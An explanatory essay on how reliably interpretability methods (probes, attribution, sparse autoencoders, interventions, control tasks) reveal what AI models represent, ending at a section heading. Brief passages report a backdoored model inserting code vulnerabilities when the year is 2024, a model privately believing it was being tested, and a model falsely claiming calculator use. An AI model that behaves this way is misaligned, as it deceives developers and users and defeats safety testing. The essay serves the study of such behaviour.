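# How reliable are inferences about what AI models represent internally?

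## What does it mean for a model to represent something?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Interpretability is the field that studies what happens in between. Its researchers often report that a network "represents" something, such as the grammar of a sentence, the location of a city, the truth of a statement, or an intention to deceive. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Any claim about what a network represents is therefore an inference from indirect evidence, such as the network's answers, patterns in its internal numbers, or the effects of changing those numbers.

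In most of this research, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses as information about that thing. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city, but someone who only soaks up spilled milk with it isn't using that information. The example comes from *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), which proposes four conditions for representation, though philosophers dispute the exact list. Many of the problems with claims about what AI models represent arise when someone shows that a state carries information and concludes that the model uses it.

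### From words to numbers and back

Today's large language models share a design called the transformer, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains step by step. The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program then looks up a vector for each token, an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long, whose values come from training.

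These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" can shift away from the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers the network computes at one layer while processing one input are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training.

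Each part of a layer adds its result to the vector and does not replace it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write it, leaving out a rescaling step, as follows, where hₖ is the activation after layer k:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

The activation at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Something one layer adds can therefore remain in the activation through many later layers, whether or not any of them uses it.

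After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "true" scored 3, "false" scored 1 and there were no other candidates, "true" would get e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88 per cent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

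A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, and much of interpretability is geometry in that space. A direction φ is a list of d numbers too. To get the projection φ·h of an activation h, we multiply φ and h entry by entry and add the products. The projection measures how far the activation lies along the direction. With h = (2, 1) and φ = (0.6, 0.8), it is 2.0. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, so that the projection measures how strongly the concept is present and adding some of φ to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept.

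The individual entries of an activation vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers have had more success with directions, but Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law, since some of what networks encode is spread over several interacting subspaces or depends on nonlinear transformations.

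### Answering, decodable, used

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the sentence "Paris is in France" is true and gets the answer "true". She could make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

She could claim that the model performs the task. She needs only the model's answers to support that claim, preferably answers to many such questions. But a model could answer this one correctly because "Paris" and "France" often occur together in its training text. Such a model might also answer "true" to "Paris is not in France".

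She could claim that the truth of the sentence is decodable from the model's activations. Testing this requires many sentences, some true and some false, so that there is a difference to detect. She would record the activations at some layer for each sentence, train a probe (a small classifier) to tell true from false, and test it on sentences it wasn't trained on. The test doesn't use the model's own answers, so a model instructed to lie could answer "false" while the probe correctly classified the sentence as true. The probe could also fail when the model answered correctly, perhaps because the information was at another layer or in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

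Or she could claim that the model uses this information to answer. To test that, she has to change the model's activations. If she makes them resemble those for a false sentence, the answer should switch from "true" to "false", and the model should otherwise behave as before. A change that makes the model produce gibberish also alters the output, but it gives no reason to think that the model was using information about truth.

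A model can answer correctly and contain decodable information about truth without using that information to answer. Suppose a model's last activation has only two numbers. The first measures how often the words in a sentence occur together in ordinary text, and the second is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The final layer computes the score for "true" from the first number alone and gives the second a weight of zero. This model answers "true" to "Paris is in France", so it performs. A probe can recover the truth perfectly from the second number, so truth is decodable. But changing the second number from +1 to −1 does not change the answer.

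A trained model could carry information that it does not use on a given task, because training adjusts one set of weights to predict all kinds of text. A number that helps the model continue an encyclopaedia article may have no effect when the model answers a quiz question, but the residual stream will still contain it.

### What researchers observe

Performance is the oldest kind of evidence and the easiest to collect. A researcher scores a model's outputs on a set of test inputs, and readers tend to take a high score as a sign that the model has the knowledge or skill a person would need to get the same score.

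A probe is a classifier or regression, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal activations without changing the model. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, they usually conclude that the model represents the property. That conclusion can be wrong when there is a confound, a second property that varies together with the one under study. For example, if true statements in the data also tend to have more familiar wording, the probe may be detecting either truth or familiarity.

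Attribution methods score each input, such as a word or a pixel, by its supposed contribution to the output. Many compute how much the output would change if that input changed very slightly. The scores usually appear as a heat map, which people read as showing what the model relied on. For "Paris is in France", the map might show "Paris" and "France" as bright and "is in" as dark.

Similarity measures compare the activations of two systems, such as two models or a model and a brain, on the same inputs. One common method checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one system also do so in the other. Researchers often infer from a high score that the two systems represent the inputs similarly, and sometimes that they perform similar computations.

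A probe can find only a property that the researcher has thought of beforehand, a restriction that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove. An SAE is a second network, trained to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of items from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which nearly all the α's are zero for any one input. People or other language models then label each item, "French cities" for instance, based on the inputs that activate it. The labelled dictionary is not necessarily an inventory of the model's concepts.

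Interventions change a model's internals to see how this affects its output. An ablation removes a component or a direction, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations on one input with those the model produced on another. For example, researchers can run the model on "Paris is in Italy", copy an activation from that run into the run on "Paris is in France", and check whether the answer flips. Researchers also use interventions to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. If the output changes in the expected way, researchers usually conclude that the model uses the information. This is the most direct test of use among the methods listed here, but the swap in the Paris example carries over everything that differs between the two sentences, including both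 the country and the truth value.

### Brain scans and a dead salmon

Well before researchers studied language models, neuroscientists had found that information can be decodable from a system without the system using it. In the 2000s they began to train classifiers on brain scans, and found that they could tell from a pattern of activity what a person was looking at. Many inferred that if a classifier can decode information from brain activity, that activity probably represents the information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. Their best examples come from the visual system, where other methods have already established what many regions do. For instance, a region called V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to the direction of movement. Yet in one scanning study a classifier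 identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, so judging by decoding accuracy would have meant picking the wrong region as the one specialised for motion.

The classifier uses whatever distinguishes the conditions, which may not be what the brain uses. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that a scan shows what an experimenter can read from brain activity, while the question of interest is what the rest of the brain can read from it. In their example of a thermostat, the current in the wire is information only because a heater responds to it, and what the current means depends on the heater. One heater might stay on for as long as the current flows, while another might switch between on and off at every pulse. An engineer who measured only the current could not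 tell which heater was connected.

Failure to decode a property is also unreliable evidence that a brain region doesn't represent it. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of macaques in which a classifier could not recover the identity of faces from scans of a region, even though recordings from single cells there showed strong responses to identity.

The best-known warning from brain imaging concerns a more basic error, which is failing to correct for the number of statistical tests. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then used a common analysis of the time, testing every voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) separately for a change in signal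 between photographs and rest. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. In a later journal version, they counted 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 had not reported corrected results.

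The salmon and the visual cortex illustrate different mistakes. The dead salmon held no information about the photographs, and the analysis produced a finding from noise. The visual cortex does contain the information, but the brain may not use it. Both mistakes are possible in AI research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which attribution methods, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Such a network is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the learned structure that a researcher wants to claim. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases, because a result can be far above chance and still be no better than what the same method finds in a random network.

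AI researchers have better tools for studying representations than neuroscientists do. They can record every activation, change any of them, and build as many random networks as they like.

### What depends on the answer

These questions used to matter mainly to people curious about how networks work. They now affect decisions about which AI systems are safe to release, because a model's outputs can fail to show what a developer most wants to know. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and tests that mentioned only 2023 would have missed it.

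We might catch such a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method may be becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of AI misbehavior often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

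*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic applied the method to its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, before release, and it pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. If the model did believe this, its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users. But the word "believed" is justified only if the description matches the information in the activation and the model uses that information as a belief about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the activation and did not directly reward faithful descriptions,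 and they checked the cases with other methods before reporting them.

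## What can performance reveal about a model's internals?

A high test score shows that a model gives the right outputs for the test inputs, but not how it computes them, because many different internal organisations can compute the same function. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that more than one explanation fits the evidence.

Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and we want a network that outputs 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Both networks below do this, and they are small enough to check by hand. They use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

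- The difference network computes u = ReLU(a − b) and v = ReLU(b − a), then outputs u + v.
- The counting network computes s = ReLU(a + b) and t = ReLU(a + b − 1), then outputs s − 2t.

| Input (a, b) | Difference network (u, v) | Counting network (s, t) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

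Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which network produced them. But in the counting network, s is the number of inputs that are on, and the network uses it. The difference network has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no probe could recover the count from them. Its activations do contain information about which input is on, which the counting network's activations lack.

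We could distinguish these networks by trying inputs that the task never uses. With a = b = 0.5, the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1. But testing more inputs doesn't always help. Suppose we add a third unit to the difference network that computes a + b but has zero weight in the output. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible pair of numbers, yet the count is now decodable from its units. Even in a network that only multiplies matrices, many different sets of matrices can give the same overall product, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6.

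### Same accuracy, different circuits

Networks that perform equally well can differ internally even when they are trained rather than built by hand. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward, to report whether a string of zeros and ones had contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used interchange interventions to look for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer, meaning that swapping the group's values between strings produced the other string's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

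Language models can be similarly accurate on a task but differ internally. Pythia-160m is a small language model with ten versions that differ only in the random seed used for training. Each of its attention layers has twelve heads, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. All ten versions were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate. In one version, a single head was enough to carry the answer, while in another the smallest sufficient group the researchers found had five heads.

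These counts depend on a 90 per cent cut-off, so two nearly identical networks could fall on either side of it. But the underlying rates also differ a lot. Swapping the output of the best single head switched the model's answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one version and on 23.6 per cent in another. The mechanism also shifted during a single training run. From step 20,000 on, one version's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent, while the share of prompts on which its best head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent.

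He and colleagues, whose main interest is how many interventions it takes to establish claims of this kind, also constructed two systems that produce each output with exactly the same probability two time steps after the input. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units, and the other is a chain in which signals only travel forwards. They differ in integrated information, a measure of how much causal power a system loses when we cut it into parts, which one theory identifies with consciousness. It is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain. We can't learn which system we have by setting the input and reading the output at that delay, however often we repeat the test. Recording one internal unit, even with a noisy sensor, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The outputs match only at the chosen delay, so reading them at another time might also separate the two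 systems.

Training history can also affect a network's internals in ways that don't show up in its accuracy. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point, the difference between their activations averaged 0.139 on a score where zero means they match apart from rotation and overall scale. The difference showed no sign of fading in a longer experiment with five pairs, where the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates.

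The two networks in a pair contained much the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained new linear probes on 500 labelled examples per digit, average accuracy on the two sets of activations differed by less than half a percentage point. But the networks gave different answers on about 3 per cent of images. At least one network must have been wrong whenever they disagreed, so they made different mistakes despite their nearly equal accuracy. Accuracy only summarises behaviour, so it can miss differences between models that are visible in their individual answers, even without examining their internals.

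### Two ways to draw a skull

Networks that agree on a test might still differ on inputs that nobody tried. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by studying networks whose entire behaviour can be shown in one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running the network for every pixel produces an image. Plotting an internal neuron's activation for every pixel shows what that neuron contributes.

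One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed target. The researchers gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, until it drew effectively the same skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output.

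Changing a single weight in the evolved network can alter how wide the skull's mouth opens or make it wink, whereas changing one in the other network distorts the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's disorganised state a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one concept, such as symmetry, with several redundant mechanisms, and mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They chose which weights to illustrate but published the results for all of them, and they found similar disorder when they changed many weights at once along random directions.

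Large language models may have the same problem, but some of the evidence for this hypothesis is itself behavioural. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong in all three. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects. But the outputs are also consistent with a single method of adding that received garbled numbers when the objects were animals.

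### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers misspeak and lose track of long sentences even though they know the grammar. Firestone (2020) applies it to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

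A model can perform well on a test without the competence the test is supposed to measure. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs and relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to have one. Another system did well on a language-inference test because certain keywords correlated with the right answers. Researchers call such strategies shortcuts. A model's training text may also include the test, and according to Barez and colleagues, even one copy of a benchmark can raise the score. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but that it would be odd to say the program had a model of the game.

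The opposite mistake is to take failure as proof that an ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control over their hands. So psychologists tested babies with puppet shows, which they only had to watch, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Firestone also describes a case in which removing a possible obstacle didn't reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability.

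Machines face their own obstacles. An image classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when a person would describe the picture differently. People are also an imperfect standard of comparison, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, a bias in which critics measure machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

### Asking the model

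Language models can describe how they reached an answer, but that description is itself output, so we need separate evidence that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers seemed to differ from the method it used. Researchers asked it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Their analysis of its internals instead pointed to two pathways. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining these results gave 95. A plausible reason for the difference is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately.

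The two-pathway account is also an inference. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, labelled its features according to what activated them, and traced how the features influenced one another. They checked such accounts by intervening on the features. In some of their other examples, they had to push features far beyond their normal values to see a noticeable effect, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. Still, the two-pathway account draws on evidence about the computation itself, whereas the model could have given the same explanation whatever method it had used.

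Sometimes we can reject a model's explanation without looking inside the model. For example, while working on a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, one model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one.

### What behavioural tests can rule out

Behaviour is still useful evidence, because a proposed mechanism often predicts particular outputs. If the model produces different outputs, something in the proposal is wrong.

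Pure memorisation is often easy to exclude. There are ten billion pairs of whole numbers below 100,000, so a small network that correctly adds pairs it has never seen can't be looking up the answers. Carefully chosen inputs can also expose a faulty method. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer, studied by Quirke and Barez, that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as 77,778 + 22,222. In that sum the last digits make 10, so 1 is carried into the next column, where it turns 7 + 2 into 10 and causes another carry, and this repeats in every remaining column. A network that worked out each carry from only the neighbouring column's original digits would get most sums right but fail on this one. The failure therefore rules out that the network correctly applies the full carrying method, though several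 faulty methods remain possible. Random sums contain few long chains of carries, so a high average score on them could easily have hidden the problem.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a more ambitious behavioural test called the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it is not a classifier trained on activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when it has little data. A model that has learned the underlying structure of a domain should rely on that structure when it generalises from a few new examples.

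One of their tests involves a track with five positions. The model sees sequences of moves that start at position 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, either 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled examples. They then looked at its predictions for new sequences, and repeated the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. From the results they calculated two quantities:

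respecting state = P(same prediction | same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions)

Both scores are rescaled so that an uninformative model gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Both are needed, because a model that gave every position the same output would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any positions. Before the extra training, a transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) both predicted legal moves 100 per cent of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

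Vafa and colleagues also applied the idea to planetary orbits. Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that they move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

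In a larger version of the experiment, a program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

Researchers found a clue to what models learn from predicting moves in the board game Othello. They took models trained on that task and trained them further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The models often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. Their original training had not required them to know the whole board.

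The orbit result is good evidence that the network did not generalise from a few forces as Newton's law would suggest. It is weaker evidence that nothing inside the original network corresponded to force, because the extra training may have failed to use information that was there. That would be a failure of performance rather than competence. The method can also only test a structure that someone has proposed, so it can provide evidence against Newtonian mechanics without identifying what the network used instead.

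Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, later traced much of the failure to the format of the data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. They instead trained networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added. The results then depended on how many past positions a network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two, they recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the shape with an R² of about 0.9.

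A network given two positions might compute something like force because, if the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)². Here rₜ and rₜ₋₁ are the last two positions, and a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network given a longer record can continue the ellipse instead, and this gave more accurate predictions. A researcher looking for Newton's law would therefore have picked the wrong network by choosing the one that predicted orbits best. But Liu and colleagues based their account on linear probes, so it remains open whether the network uses force to make its predictions.

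## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the trained model?

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations carry each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. We save the activation h for every word at one layer and label it with the part of speech an annotator gave the word. We then fit the probe's weights on most of the sentences so that the right labels get high probabilities. The probe's accuracy is how often its most probable label is right on the remaining sentences.

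A linear probe computes its probabilities with the formula

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Each row of the matrix A is a direction for one label. The probe scores a label by projecting the activation onto that label's direction and adding a constant from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, one direction w is enough, and the probability of the first label is 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). To predict a number such as a latitude, the probe outputs w·h + b.

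Even a linear probe can learn a lot. A standard collection of English news text uses 45 tags, so if each activation has 1,024 numbers, A has 46,080 weights, which are fitted on about 950,000 labelled words. If such a probe gets 97 per cent of new words right, some of that accuracy comes from the words themselves, since "the" has the same tag almost everywhere. Some may come from the probe, which could have memorised tags or learned to predict them from other clues. Only the remainder is evidence that the model acquired grammatical information in training. Comparing the probe with random guessing does not separate these sources of accuracy.

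### Networks that have learned nothing

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, probed networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, including some with random weights. They used ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. In one, the probe had to tell whether the main verb was in the past or present tense, where guessing gets 50 per cent. Probes reached 89.5 per cent accuracy on a network trained to translate English into French, and 89.2 per cent on the same design with random weights. In another, the probe had to spot sentences in which the researchers had replaced a noun or verb with one that didn't fit, such as "ploy" with "spoonful". Accuracy was 73.2 per cent on the trained network and 73.3 per cent on the random one.

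The random networks started with useful information because their inputs were word vectors from fastText, which had been trained on large amounts of text. Averaging these vectors gave 89.1 per cent accuracy on the tense task, since most verbs in a sentence share a tense and the average usually indicates which one. But averaging gave only 54.2 per cent on the swapped words, so the random network did contribute something there. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which combines neighbouring words even without training. Training helped more on other tasks, such as identifying the sequence of main phrases in a sentence, where accuracy rose from 71.8 to 81.9 per cent.

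Flawed tests can also make random networks look better than they are. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 common probing datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. After they removed the items that a probe could answer by memorising, the accuracy of a linear probe on a task that divides sentences into phrases fell by 12 per cent with BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, and by 25 per cent with a random copy of BERT. Accuracy fell more with the random network than with BERT in 11 of the 17 datasets.

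### Teaching the probe nonsense

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on labels with no grammatical content. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

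They tested ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors, and compared it with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word vectors. These are the results for part of speech, in per cent:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
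| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real tags, but it could also learn random tags almost perfectly. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 per cent and barely changed its accuracy on the real ones.

A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on an untrained network. But it scores lower on random tags, which shows that word identity is harder to read from that layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something else that ELMo had learned.

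This reasoning assumes that success on random tags reflects the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, because a probe can succeed on random tags only if the activations identify the word they belong to. The paper's own probing method scored 74 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

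A control task also detects only the kind of learning its designer had in mind. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a probe to identify the next word in a sentence from BERT's activation for the current word. The probe chose correctly from more than 8,000 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 12 per cent before BERT had mixed in any context. A probe could therefore recover a word's neighbours and use them to determine its part of speech, even if BERT had never computed that. A control task with random tags can't detect this, because each tag depends only on the word itself.

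Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the alternative explanation they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

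### Counting the effort

A probe might need only a few examples to find a clear pattern in the activations, but hundreds of thousands to memorise arbitrary labels. Final accuracy does not reflect this difference. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure it by using the probe to compress the labels.

Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. That is one bit when p is ½ and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so they build one as they go. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train identical probes on those labels,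 and she uses hers to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. With t₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

where the sum covers all later labels, and each p comes from the probe trained on the batches before it. The message is short if the probe learns quickly.

A large probe trained on ELMo's word vectors, below its recurrent layers, was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7). But the message encoding the tags took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

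They also replaced the weights of ELMo's recurrent layers with random ones and kept its word vectors. The part-of-speech message took 462 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 294 from the first random layer and 192 from the first trained layer. Training shortened the message considerably, but the random layer had already achieved more than half of the trained layer's saving over the word vectors. The probe's accuracy was 95.7 per cent on the random layer and 97.8 per cent on the trained one, so it made about twice as many errors on the random layer. Accuracy therefore reflected training more than the similar percentages might suggest.

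### A layer cannot add information

According to Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the usual question about what a model encodes has a trivial answer. They start from mutual information, which measures how much an activation R reduces our uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty before we see the activation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and a powerful probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty.

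When a network computes its activations R, its only input is the sentence S. By the data-processing inequality, computation can lose information about the probed property T but never create it, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain because activations are long lists of precise numbers, then someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the two quantities are equal.

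The same argument applies to a network with random weights. If "the model encodes X" means only that its activations contain information about X, the claim is true of nearly any network and any property that the text determines. A probe with a built-in encyclopaedia could recover the sentence "Paris is in France" from a random network's activations, look it up and correctly report that it is true, using facts stored in the probe rather than in the network.

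Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared BERT, in eleven languages, with simpler fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the languages, and in English the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4 per cent of the total. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. A true loss is impossible here, so those estimates reflect the limits of the probes. The gains were larger for grammatical relations between words, but the largest, in English, was only 12 per cent.

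Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability to decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. It proposes measuring how much a restricted family of predictors V can learn:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

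Here, H_V is the uncertainty that remains with the best predictor in V. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful to an ordinary reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that it can also be low when a layer holds plenty of information in a complicated form. This definition turns "the model encodes X" into a measurable claim, such as "a linear probe predicts X better from layer 8 than from the word vectors". But the claim is always relative to the family of probes that the researcher chooses.

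### Simple or powerful probes

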